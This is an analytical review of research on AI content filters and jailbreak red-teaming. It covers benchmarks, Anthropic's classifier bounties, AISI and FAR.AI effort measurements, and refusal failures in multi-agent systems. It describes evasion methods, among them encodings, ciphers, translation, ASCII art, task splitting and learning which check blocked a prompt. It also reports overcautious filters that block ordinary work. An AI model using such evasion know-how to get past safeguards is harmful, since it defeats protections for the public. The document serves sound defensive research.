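Llama Guard's 96% is for requests in plain language. Yang and colleagues, who worked with the toll-road operator Transurban on a customer service assistant, applied ten known jailbreak methods to 1,879 harmful requests and tested filters on both the plain requests and the resulting 18,790 jailbreak prompts. Llama Guard flagged 82% of the plain requests but only 57% of the jailbreaks. OpenAI's moderation service flagged 77% of the plain requests and 39% of the jailbreaks.

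Much of Llama Guard's loss came from text it could not read. It flagged 3% of requests in Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as letters and digits, and 5% of those in a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter along the alphabet. It flagged 33% of requests translated into Zulu. This resembles the case in the proof by Ball and colleagues, but these disguises take little computing to undo.

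DecipherGuard decodes or translates disguised prompts before the filter reads them. It first tries to decode the text as Base64. If that fails, it checks whether the language is Zulu and, if so, sends the text to an online service for translation. Otherwise it tries each Caesar shift until a language detector recognises English. The result goes to a copy of Llama Guard that the researchers had trained further on 940 jailbreak prompts. This combination flagged 99% of the Base64 prompts, 85% of the Caesar ciphers and 76% of the Zulu translations. It flagged 94% of all the jailbreaks, although the paper's introduction gives 92%.

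Yang and colleagues also tested the two parts separately:

| Version | Jailbreaks flagged |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard alone | 58% |
| With decoding | 76% |
| With extra training | 92% |
| With both | 94% |

Decoding adds little delay and improves results for a developer who cannot retrain a filter. It added 38 milliseconds to a check that took 333, and nearly all of the added time went to trying different shifts of the alphabet. Once the filter had the extra training, decoding improved results by less than two percentage points.

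The training result is harder to interpret because the 940 examples came from the same ten jailbreak methods as the test. The filter may have learned to recognise those methods without getting better at recognising harm. A fairer test would leave one method out of the training and check whether the filter still catches it. The decoder's results have a similar limit, since its designers built it for the same three disguises they tested.

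Yang and colleagues' scores imply that false positives also rose, from about 0.1% to about 1.1% of everyday instructions, although they write that their design reduces false alarms. In the example with 100,000 requests, that would be roughly 1,100 wrongly flagged requests instead of 100. Some developers would accept this increase for the extra protection.

### General models against specialised filters

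A developer could also ask a capable general model, instead of a specialised filter, whether a prompt is harmful. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn tested this in January and February 2025 with BELLS, a benchmark from the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA) in Paris. They gave six general models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a short instruction to label each prompt 0 for benign or 1 for harmful. They compared the results with those of five specialised filters, which also checked only prompts.

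GPT-4 did best overall, flagging about 87% of harmful requests, whether plain or jailbroken, and 1.5% of harmless ones. The researchers had used GPT-4 to help label the prompts, which gave it a slight advantage. The best specialised filter was a version of NVIDIA's NeMo that relied on a general model, GPT-3.5, with a more elaborate instruction. It flagged 19% of harmless prompts.

A filter called LLM Guard flagged 80% of the jailbreaks but only 0.2% of harmful requests made without one. (The paper's summary table swaps these two figures, as its breakdown by type of harm shows.) LLM Guard seems to detect the features of jailbreaks rather than harmful content. Its makers built it for that purpose, but Mariaccia and colleagues argue that a real product has to deal with both.

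They also found that general models often answered requests that they classified as harmful when asked separately. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of such requests, and Mistral Large answered more than half. A developer could therefore block some harmful requests by first asking the model whether a request is harmful, though this would mean paying for an extra call to the model. The proofs left open whether a filter as strong as the model could help, and in these cases it would have.

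BELLS-O, the 2026 successor, complicates the earlier conclusion. Waibl and colleagues compared filters from 17 developers on several tasks, and none of the three sells filters. They point out that in an earlier comparison by the vendor Guardrails AI, the vendor's own products led most categories. Some of the best results from BELLS-O were:

| Task | Filter | Type | Flagged | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
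| Plain harmful requests | Qwen3Guard-8B | Specialised | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| Plain harmful requests | gpt-oss-120b | General | 93.5% | 0.3% |
| Harmful answers | Qwen3Guard-8B | Specialised | 95.8% | 0.0% |
| Harmful answers | GPT-5.2 | General | 95.4% | 0.0% |
| Jailbreaks | Lakera Guard | Specialised | 95.3% | 81.9% |
| Jailbreaks | GPT-5.2 | General | 90.5% | 15.9% |
| Prompt injections | PIGuard | Specialised | 92.1% | 0.3% |

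On plain requests and answers, the best specialised filters had caught up with general models and were about five times as fast. Qwen3Guard took 0.19 seconds to check a request, against 0.72 for gpt-oss-120b. False positives were near zero partly because the test left out borderline requests, which Xin and colleagues included in their matched pairs.

A filter's cost depended more on how the researchers ran it than on its type. Qwen3Guard cost 13 cents per 1,000 requests when it checked them one at a time, but less than half a cent when it checked many at once. GPT-5.2 cost 95 cents per 1,000 answers.

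General models did better on jailbreaks. Lakera Guard caught the most jailbreaks but also flagged 82% of the harmless prompts, and every specialised jailbreak detector flagged more than a quarter of them. The harmless prompts were framed the way jailbreaks are, for example as a role-play scenario. Waibl and colleagues count flagging one as an error because the person wants nothing harmful.

A developer might reasonably disagree, since few ordinary users put a harmless question inside a jailbreak, and blocking the few who do may cause little harm. The 82% does not predict results on normal traffic, but it does show that a high detection rate can come from recognising a jailbreak's format, in which case a new format may get through. The original BELLS score excluded harmless questions inside jailbreaks, so the issue did not arise.

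Within a family of general models, the newer or larger one usually raised fewer false alarms but rarely caught more attacks. GPT-5.4, for example, flagged fewer harmless prompts than GPT-5.2 (12.5% against 15.9%), but also fewer jailbreaks (86.4% against 90.5%). Upgrading the model behind a filter therefore doesn't necessarily make the filter stricter.

When the harmful words were drawn as ASCII art, 17 of 19 filters detected less than half of the prompts, and the median detection rate was 12%. The other two filters did better but also flagged most harmless prompts written the same way. A filter could refuse all ASCII art with little effect on most products, but a rule like this only works against a disguise that someone has already noticed.

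Two specialised detectors, PIGuard and Lakera Guard, beat every general model at detecting prompt injections. The comparison was somewhat unfair because Waibl and colleagues had asked the general models to look for harm, not injected instructions. An injection need not contain anything harmful, as the hidden line in the job applicant's CV showed.

Waibl and colleagues also found a flaw in the first version of their benchmark. A small filter model from Mistral scored 97%, well ahead of the others, but another Mistral model had written some of the harmful prompts. The researchers suspected that the filter was recognising the other model's style. After a different model paraphrased those prompts, the filter's score fell to 94%, while no other filter's score changed much. Any benchmark with machine-written prompts could have the same problem.

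BELLS-O includes no multi-turn conversations, agents or real traffic. The researchers ran its jailbreak tests only once, but repeated the tests on plain requests and answers five times.

### Partial answers and the weakest stage

All these filter tests count a text as either caught or missed. In *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses*, Dhahbi and Thimmaraju (2026) instead looked at how much harmful information a product gives away and tried to work out which stage of its defences had failed. In a February 2026 study, they rewrote 81 harmful requests with 13 techniques and sent the results to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for a total of 3,312 test cases.

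Another language model graded each answer from 0, a full refusal, to 3, full compliance. A conventional count includes only the threes, and by that count 22.6% of the attempts succeeded. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju also calculated a weighted rate in which a grade of 1 counts as a third of a success and a grade of 2 as two-thirds. About 7% of the answers got a 1 and 41.7% got a 2, so the weighted rate was

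$$0.226 + \tfrac{2}{3}(0.417) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.07) \approx 0.527.$$

Nearly all of the difference between 22.6% and 52.7% comes from answers that gave most of the requested information but not all of it. It would be wrong to count these as complete defensive successes, but counting each as two-thirds of a successful attack may be too high, because an answer that leaves out the one hard step may be useless to an attacker. The weighted figure of 52.7% is an average severity score, so it doesn't mean that half of the attempts worked.

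The grading may also have been too harsh. Some of the techniques reworded a request so that a good answer would look like ordinary safety information. The grader received the category of harm but not the original request, so it could mark useful advice on preventing a crime as a leak. The study had no harmless control prompts, so a model that refused to discuss crime prevention at all would have scored better. Claude Sonnet 4 was both the grader and one of the three models tested, and it had the best score. However, its grades matched a human's on 91 of 100 answers the researchers checked.

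Dhahbi and Thimmaraju sorted the techniques by the defence each was meant to bypass. The weighted success rate was 13% for techniques that disguised the wording of the request, 60% for those that gave the request a respectable purpose, and between 72% and 79% for those aimed at checks on the model's output. They conclude that output defences are the weakest.

That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. The researchers saw only prompts and answers, so they could not tell whether an output filter had misjudged an answer or whether there was no output filter. They call their sequence of checkpoints a useful abstraction, not a claim about how the products work inside. The prompts aimed at output checks also gave the request a respectable purpose, as did those aimed at judging intent, so their higher success reflects both techniques. BELLS-O tested output filters directly, and the leading ones did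 about as well on harmful answers as on harmful requests, but those answers were openly harmful, while the ones in this study often were not.

The finding about disguised wording is more reliable because it doesn't depend on assumptions about hidden stages. On all three models, simple changes to the spelling or layout of a request worked slightly less well than asking directly. In one case, Claude's response identified the trick and refused the request. Large models can evidently detect some disguises of this kind, even though small filters such as Llama Guard miss others.

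The researchers also repeated a sample of their tests ten times. The grades stayed within one level of each other in 92% of the 309 combinations of prompt, technique and model, but in nine of them the grades ranged from full refusal to full compliance.

Dhahbi and Thimmaraju did not run Llama Guard or any other separate filter on the answers they collected, and they call this an important open question. Such a test would show how many of the partial answers an output filter can catch. Adding genuine safety advice to the test set would also show how much of that advice the filter blocks.

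## Red-team tests of purpose-built filters

Benchmarks test filters on jailbreaks written in advance, but a real attacker can watch a prompt fail, change it and try again. A benchmark score therefore overstates how well a filter will protect a product against adaptive attacks.

Persistence alone makes a large difference. Suppose a filter stops 99.9% of attempts, which would look excellent in a benchmark, and each attempt has the same independent chance of getting through. The chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

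$$1 - 0.999^{k},$$

which is 63% after 1,000 attempts and 95% after 3,000. Someone who learns from each failure should need fewer.

Red-teaming measures how much effort attackers need. Some developers run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for the flaws they report. Outside evaluators such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, attack the products of several companies and can compare them. If a red team finds no flaws, that shows only that its members failed in the time they had. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues warn in *STACK* (2025) that a time-limited exercise could severely overestimate a system's security.

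### From written rules to a trained filter

Anthropic has published detailed red-team results for its Constitutional Classifiers, filters aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described the first version, which has one classifier for prompts and another for answers.

The process starts with a "constitution", a list in plain English of permitted and restricted kinds of content. The chemical weapons version permits explanations of high-school chemistry but not of how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training then writes questions in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Anthropic translates and rewords these texts or recasts them in the style of known jailbreaks, and uses a model to invent further attacks from descriptions of existing techniques. It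 then adds harmless material from contractors and trains the classifiers on all of it.

The list of permitted content keeps the classifiers from flagging all chemistry as harmful. When a new threat appears, the developers can edit the list and generate new training data without first collecting real examples.

The two classifiers compensate for each other's weaknesses. The output classifier scores the answer as the model writes it and stops the response if the score gets too high. It processes only the answer, so it could miss harmful content that is encoded. Anthropic therefore trained the input classifier to block prompts that try to set up a code.

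Sharma and colleagues measured the classifiers' combined effect on a sample of prompts from their red-team programme. With no classifiers, the safety-trained model gave harmful answers to about 14% of the prompts. The input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding the output classifier cut it to 0.5%, so the second check stopped three-quarters of the attacks that got past the first. The starting figure was low, probably because many red teamers had already changed their questions to evade the filters.

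### The 2024 bounty and the public demo

Sharma and colleagues worried mainly about universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work on the great majority of forbidden questions in a subject. Making a weapon takes many steps, and an untrained person would need reliable help with nearly all of them.

About 183 of the 405 people invited to attack a prototype took an active part. Each tried to get it to answer ten forbidden questions, for a reward of up to $15,000. The paper estimates that participants spent 4,720 hours on the attacks, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Its headline figure of "over 3,000 hours" is based on the low end of that interval.

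An automated grader compared each answer with one from a model that had no safety training. None of the 113 reports had at least half as much detail as the comparison answers on all ten questions, though nine did on more than six. When answers had to match the unprotected model's level of detail, no participant succeeded on more than six questions, even with all of their reports combined.

Partial success may not be enough for an attacker who needs a good answer at every step of a task. If the task has ten steps and the chance of a good answer at each is 60%, the chance of getting all ten is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues use a similar model and call it illustrative. This kind of model assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker can't fill a gap from a textbook, so it probably makes the filter look more protective than it is.

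The bigger problem was that the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary requests on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, which is too many for a commercial product. The grading was also imperfect, because very long answers could earn points without being very useful.

One report appeared to contain a universal jailbreak. The classifier had correctly flagged the answer, but the software around it then sent up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words). Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed this problem.

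Anthropic then built a version that needed less compute and had a longer list of permitted content. Compared with using no classifiers, it cut the success rate of machine-written jailbreaks about chemical weapons from 86% to 4.4%, while increasing compute by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. The increase in refusals, about 19 in a sample of 5,000 conversations, was not statistically significant. When Anthropic used the same methods for the wider range of weapons in the bounty, the filter refused about 1.74% of traffic.

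The 4.4% figure comes from a fixed test. In February 2025, Anthropic also let the public attack a system guarding against chemical weapons questions for a week. According to Anthropic's post on the demo, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four people then did, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak.

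The demo was easier to attack than a real product because participants had a grader that showed whether an answer was good enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. However, participants had only seven days, while a real attacker can keep trying.

### What the successor changed

The first version's main weakness was that each classifier read only one side of the conversation. An answer written in code can look harmless without the prompt that explains the code, a problem Glukhov and colleagues had described in theory. *Constitutional Classifiers++* replaces the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the preceding conversation.

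Disguising a request and its answer also makes the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. Its score fell to 49% under one such jailbreak and 32.3% under another, while random guessing would score 25%. Some successful jailbreaks may therefore produce bad advice, though the gap between the two scores suggests attackers could find methods that reduce the model's capability less.

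The exchange classifier needed 50% more computing than the old pair of classifiers. Anthropic reduced the computing by running a lightweight check first and sending only suspicious exchanges to a more demanding one. The first check can be oversensitive because a false alarm there uses some extra computing but doesn't cause a refusal.

In the final version, the first check is a probe, a simple formula that reads the main model's internal signals while it writes. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, the paper puts the cost of a probe at about 377,000 operations per token, against 8 billion for a small separate classifier. If the probe's score is high enough, a classifier reads the exchange as well, and the system combines the two scores:

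$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

The probe and the classifier make less similar mistakes than two separate classifiers do, so combining them catches more.

The paper compares four designs. It counts a jailbreak as a high-risk vulnerability if the jailbreak gets at least half the detail on more than five of eight questions.

| Design | Computing (old pair = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Live traffic refused |
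|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The fortyfold reduction in computing is relative to the exchange classifier. The final version uses about one twenty-ninth as much computing as the old pair.

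In the newer paper's own comparison, the new system reduced refusals by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%, though both intermediate designs refused less than the final one. Anthropic's announcement describes an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% comes from the 2025 study, which used different settings and a different sample. The probe on its own flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, so mistakes may affect scientists disproportionately.

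The evidence on robustness is weaker because there were so few successful attacks. At the old pair's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average. If attempts were independent, a system no better than the old pair would still have one or none about 12% of the time. Together, the three designs that read both sides had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old pair. That is better evidence that reading both sides helps, but the questions and prizes changed between tests.

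No one in the final bounty, which took about 1,736 hours, found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions. No one in the bounty had found one for the two-stage version either, but according to a footnote, outside experts did, with substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

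### An open pipeline

Outsiders can't examine the internals of Anthropic's filters. McKenzie and colleagues, from AISI and the research nonprofit FAR.AI, built a comparable pipeline from models that anyone can download. They put an input filter and an output filter around the main model, Qwen3-14B, and tried different filters, all smaller than the main model.

ShieldGemma did best among the specialised filters, but Gemma 2, the general model Google built it from, did better when its instructions included a few worked examples. This result agrees with the early BELLS results, though the test predates the newer specialised filters in BELLS-O.

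The researchers used three standard attacks and two sets of requests. One set, ClearHarm, contains only requests with no plausible innocent use. Most of the specialised filters did worse on it than on the broader set, which is worrying because these are the requests a filter most needs to stop. With the prompted Gemma 2 filters on, the attack success rate on ClearHarm was 0%.

To make the comparison fair, the researchers set every pipeline to refuse 15% of a set of harmless requests, a rate they acknowledge is impractically high. A product with 100,000 harmless requests a day would wrongly refuse 15,000 of them at that rate, compared with 50 at a rate of 0.05%. The zero therefore shows what these filters can do when a developer accepts a very high rate of false positives.

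Even with that advantage, attacks designed for layered pipelines succeeded on 71% of ClearHarm requests when the attacker could tell which check had blocked a prompt. They succeeded on 33% in a test meant to represent an attacker who could not tell.

### The price of telling attackers less

McKenzie and colleagues recommend changes that would give attackers less to learn from. The gap between 71% and 33% suggests that these changes would help, but the two attacks also differed in other ways, including how much computing they used. The paper doesn't report testing the same pipeline with the changes in place.

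One recommendation is to make refusals from the model and from filters look the same. The main model could write them all. For a filter that flags one request in 2,000, the extra computing would be trivial.

Vague refusals would hurt legitimate users most. A biologist who knows that a filter misread her question can rephrase it, complain or apply for wider access. If she gets only a vague refusal, she may conclude that the model can't help. Developers would also find it harder to debug their products, though the company could still record the reason for each refusal in its private logs.

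Anthropic's apps currently tell users when another model has taken over. It would be hard to hide that switch without misleading users about which model had answered them.

Response times can also reveal which check blocked a prompt, because a filter that rejects a prompt immediately replies faster than a model that has read it. McKenzie and colleagues suggest running every request through all the stages, even after one has flagged it. If the input filter blocks a share $b$ of requests, the main model's workload rises by

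$$\frac{b}{1-b}.$$

At the 15% refusal rate in their experiment, that is about 18% more work. At 0.05%, it is almost nothing.

Staged filters like Anthropic's could need much more computing. The second classifier reads only about 5.5% of exchanges, and running it on all of them would take about 18 times as much. Anthropic estimates that the present system would add roughly 1% to the computing for Claude Opus 4, so checking every exchange with both classifiers would add something like 18%, not far below the 23.7% of the 2025 system. This matters only if the second check noticeably slows an answer. A fixed delay would use no extra computing, but every user would have to wait.

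The remaining advice is to keep filter models private and make them unlike public ones, so that attackers can't test their attacks on a copy. Companies would have to stop releasing models closely related to their filters or offering them as separate moderation services. They could also train filters on private data or start from an unreleased model.

A large developer can do this fairly easily, and Anthropic already trains its classifiers from its own Claude models. A small company usually has to start from a public model, though it can add private training data. Secrecy also makes research harder. Xin and colleagues and the BELLS teams could compare filters only because they had access to them, and much of what is known about false positives comes from tests like theirs. Giving selected evaluators private access would preserve some of that scrutiny, but fewer people could test the filters.

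Similar refusals and a private filter seem worth adopting for the most dangerous subjects, where false positives are rare and a successful attack could do great harm. For a shopping assistant, clear explanations are probably more useful.

### Hours of expert effort

The UK AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, though the effort required varies, according to its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*. For two leading systems released six months apart, the time an expert needed to break the safeguards against biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours. A publicly known method worked on the earlier system, but the later system required a new method.

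That is real progress, but the comparison is between two unnamed systems. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by the head of AISI's red team, reports less even results. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took about 5 hours, while those for other harmful content took 10 minutes. Models that anyone can download were 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones, partly because their users can remove any outside filter.

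More capable models were not reliably harder to jailbreak. AISI compared scores on GPQA with resistance to attack and found $R^2 = 0.097$, so capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance. The institute thinks the effort a company puts into its defences matters most. It also notes that a more capable model can be easier to attack if it can read a language or encoding that its filter can't.

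In spring 2026, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyberattacks, The Decoder reported. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked. Testing before release often has this problem, because the product that customers receive may differ from the one the red team attacked.

Seven hours is not much protection against a government or a criminal group with skilled staff, though AISI expects a novice to take far longer. These figures measure only the time to find a jailbreak. Once somebody shares one, others can use it until the developer fixes it. In The Indian Express's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, Davies describes passing findings to the companies so they can try to fix the jailbreaks.

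FAR.AI measures jailbreaking effort in dollars. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), its researchers combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,500 attacks on each of four models. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the researchers had found none after spending $14,200.

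FAR.AI calls this standard "a floor, not a ceiling", and Fable 5's history supports that description. Before the leaderboard appeared, a jailbreak of Fable 5 had already prompted US export controls. The model returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked that technique in over 99% of cases, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. That figure measures protection against one known method, while the leaderboard covers many more, all drawn from techniques that were already public.

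### One model with two sets of safeguards

Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, so comparing them can show what is lost by adding filters. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply to use Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

The system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published in June 2026, reports that Fable 5 did about as well on cybersecurity tests as the older Opus 4.8, because classifiers had detected the tasks and routed them to the older model. This is good evidence that the classifiers catch undisguised requests, but such tests don't show how they handle disguised ones.

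Anthropic widened the safety margin for Fable 5.1, released in September, because the model was better at cyberattacks. According to the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the classifiers raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but trigger more often than those on Opus 5. Anthropic found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity, though this does not rule out less severe ones.

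paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a software blogger's commentary, points out that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. In paddo's view, cyber safeguards caused the gap by interrupting tasks that had nothing to do with cybersecurity. A company using Fable for ordinary programming would notice that kind of loss, which a refusal rate averaged over all traffic can hide.

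According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests of the system ran on the fallback model. An orchestration layer that reroutes suspicious requests therefore has to defend the second model too, although an attacker who succeeds there gets help only from the weaker model.

Fable 5.2, released in November, blocks much less. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in early testing Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If those two subjects account for all the blocks, and $w$ is the share that concerned cybersecurity under Fable 5.1, then

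$$0.60w + 0.40(1-w) = 0.55,$$

so $w$ is about 0.75. Most of the reduction therefore came from cybersecurity, where paddo had found the cost to ordinary work.

Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. Harmful requests are rare, so most of the requests that are no longer blocked are probably legitimate, but counting blocks can't show whether jailbreaks have become easier. AISI, the evaluator METR and the firm Frontier Design tested the underlying model before release. Comparing the two sets of safeguards would require red teamers to attack Fable 5.1 and 5.2 with the same questions for the same amount of time.

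## Experiments with systems that divide a task among agents

The red teams in the previous section mostly attacked one main model and the filters around it. In a product with an orchestrator, the orchestrator and every sub-agent can refuse a harmful request, so there are more chances for a refusal. But each agent may see only part of the request, and the part it doesn't see may contain the reason to refuse.

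Suppose a library's AI assistant must not let anyone reserve a study room for more than two hours a day, and a student asks for room 4 from nine until five. An agent that reads this request can see that it breaks the rule. But if an orchestrator splits it into four two-hour bookings and gives each to a different sub-agent, each sub-agent sees that its own booking is allowed and makes it. The student gets the room all day, although every sub-agent applied the rule correctly.

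Glukhov and colleagues described a user who deliberately splits a forbidden task, as people have done in recorded cases of misuse. In the library, the student made one honest request and the orchestrator split it. Orchestrators split tasks for ordinary reasons, such as keeping instructions short enough for a small, cheap model to follow.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that two agents can each be safe on every input and still form an unsafe system. Testing each agent separately therefore can't establish that the system is safe. Like the proofs about filters, this one shows only that such a pair exists, so experiments are needed to find out how often real systems behave this way.

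### Teams of agents against a single agent

*Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting* (Arora, Joel and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with five multi-agent designs. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft Research, built a framework called SafeAgents that gives every design the same harmful tasks. All the agents used OpenAI's GPT-4o. The paper describes no separate filters and attributes refusals to the model's own training.

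Three of the designs had a central orchestrator: Magentic-One, LangGraph and OpenAI Agents, all published frameworks for building agents. In the other two, Swarm and a second version of LangGraph, the agents passed work directly to one another.

The tasks came from four existing benchmarks. RedCode contains requests to run harmful code. SafeArena contains harmful tasks on copies of real websites, and AgentHarm contains openly harmful requests that require tools. Agent Security Bench (ASB) adds an injected instruction to a harmless request. The table shows the percentage of tasks each system fully completed.

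| System | RedCode | ASB | SafeArena | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 62.5 | 81.5 | 46.0 | 57.3 |
| Magentic-One | 83.7 | 92.5 | 33.6 | 29.0 |
| LangGraph with orchestrator | 52.8 | 75.6 | 16.8 | 19.0 |
| OpenAI Agents | 69.8 | 70.7 | not tested | 20.5 (doubtful) |
| Swarm | 73.0 | 99.0 | 15.9 | 65.9 |
| LangGraph without orchestrator | 24.5 | 84.0 | 17.6 | 27.6 |

The doubtful entry is in a row whose percentages add up to 113.4%. In that row, OpenAI Agents refused 87.4% of the AgentHarm tasks immediately, refused another 0.8% after starting, and tried but failed to complete 4.7%. If those figures are right, it completed at most 7.1% of the tasks.

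Dividing the work made the agents more dangerous in some tests and less dangerous in others. Magentic-One completed far more of the RedCode tasks than the single agent, but about half as many of the AgentHarm tasks. Across the table, the multi-agent systems did worse than the single agent in 7 of 19 comparisons and better in 12.

Refusals explain much of the contrast. On RedCode, the single agent refused 28% of the tasks and Magentic-One refused 4%. On AgentHarm, the single agent refused 40% and Magentic-One refused 56%. AgentHarm's requests are openly harmful, so an extra agent that reads the whole request gives the system another chance to refuse. Harm in code is often harder to see, and on RedCode the extra agents mostly helped complete the tasks.

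A low completion rate can also come from failed attempts. LangGraph with an orchestrator completed fewer RedCode tasks than the single agent, but it refused only 12% of them. It tried and failed at another 35%, compared with 10% for the single agent. A more capable model in the same system might complete many of the tasks it failed.

The paper suggests that systems without an orchestrator do better where context matters, because each agent sees the whole task, and it cites their low scores on SafeArena. But LangGraph with an orchestrator scored 16.8% on SafeArena, between the two systems without one. The three designs with orchestrators differed by more than 30 percentage points on RedCode, so the presence of an orchestrator is a poor guide to how safe a product is.

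The ASB figures need particular caution because some of the injected instructions printed in the paper are mundane, such as a request to review the grounds for retracting a journal article. Completing one is a security failure but may do no harm.

### How refusals failed

Two systems can complete the same harmful task for different reasons. To find out why, Arora and colleagues had another model, GPT-4.1, read the log of each run that used an orchestrator and record which agent, if any, refused and whether the refusal stopped the run. These labels matched human labels 95% of the time, according to the slides for a talk also called *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting* (Arora, Joel and colleagues, 2026).

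In some runs, the planner refused the request and the system continued anyway. Magentic-One's software pastes whatever the planner writes under a line introducing the plan, so the orchestrator can receive an apology in place of a plan, along with the user's original request and a list of available sub-agents. In one log from the paper, the orchestrator then ordered the first step of the task. This is a failure of enforcement, since the planner was right to refuse but no code acted on the refusal.

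OpenAI Agents most often continued after its planner had objected. On ASB, its planner refused or gave a warning in 58% of runs, and three-quarters of those runs went ahead. For Magentic-One, the frequency is unclear. The paper reports that sub-agents stopped 52% of its AgentHarm runs, and interprets this as a sign that the system relied on them after its planner had refused. But the paper defines this category as runs in which the planner had not refused. It labeled less than 1% of the runs as ignored planner refusals.

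A second problem was that sub-agents received orders without context. One SafeArena task was to create a web forum attacking a named actor. LangGraph gave its browsing agent the whole task, and the agent refused. Magentic-One gave its browsing agent one action at a time, such as opening a page or clicking a button, so the agent had no reason to object. Across SafeArena, 66% of Magentic-One's runs drew no objection from any agent, compared with 30% of LangGraph's.

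This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of context, however. LangGraph's planner stopped 52% of runs before any sub-agent started, while Magentic-One's stopped 3%. Among the runs that got past the planner, sub-agents stopped 33% in LangGraph and 31% in Magentic-One. The tasks that got past LangGraph's stricter planner were probably less obviously harmful, so its sub-agents may still have been better at detecting harm. But most of the gap between 66% and 30% came from the planning stage.

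The paper also attributes harm to systems that write a complete plan first and then carry it out without reconsidering whether it is safe. Its main evidence is the same 66% figure for Magentic-One, which works this way. But Magentic-One also gives orders one click at a time, so its results can't show how much harm each feature causes. That would take tests that change one feature at a time. *ORBIT* (2026) offers a way to run them by converting single-agent benchmarks into tests for teams of agents and letting researchers adjust how the agents are connected and how much memory they share.

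Finally, an orchestrator could override a sub-agent's refusal. In one run, a LangGraph sub-agent declined a task and the orchestrator gave it to another sub-agent, which complied. This was rare, affecting less than 5% of runs in every system and benchmark. The label also covers refusals that came after an earlier step had already done the damage, so some of those cases were not overrides.

Far more often, no agent refused. This was the case in 79% of Magentic-One's runs on RedCode and 81% of LangGraph's, and better handling of refusals would have made no difference in those runs. (For OpenAI Agents on RedCode, the paper repeats Magentic-One's figures, rounded, almost certainly by mistake.)

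GPT-4o was already an old model when the paper appeared in November 2025, and OpenAI has since released much newer ones, including GPT-5.6 and Astra, so the percentages probably don't apply to current models. The design faults depend less on the model, because software that pastes a refusal where a plan should go will do so whichever model generated the refusal.

The choice of model affects which stage refuses. When the researchers repeated two of the benchmarks with Qwen3-30B, a smaller model, Magentic-One's planner never refused an AgentHarm task, but its sub-agents stopped 82% of the runs. On RedCode, at least 90% of runs in each of the three systems went through without a refusal. A developer who switches to a cheaper model may therefore lose the stage that caught most harmful requests, even if the total number of refusals on an easy benchmark hardly changes.

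The paper's introduction states that simple changes to prompts can bring significant security benefits, but the paper reports no test of any such change.

### Harmless instructions with harmful results

A clearer test of lost context is to give the same model the same task with and without an orchestrator. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) does this with OS-Blind, a benchmark for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing.

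All 300 tasks start with an innocent instruction. In about half of them, the danger is already on the computer or the web, for example a fake login page or a misleading pop-up. In the rest, carrying out the instruction causes the harm, as when a user asks the agent to forward a document that turns out to contain passwords. The agent has to notice the problem as it works. No task includes a jailbreak attempt, so the results show what happens when a model loses context rather than how well it resists jailbreaks. When the researchers rewrote the instructions to be openly malicious, harmful outcomes fell sharply.

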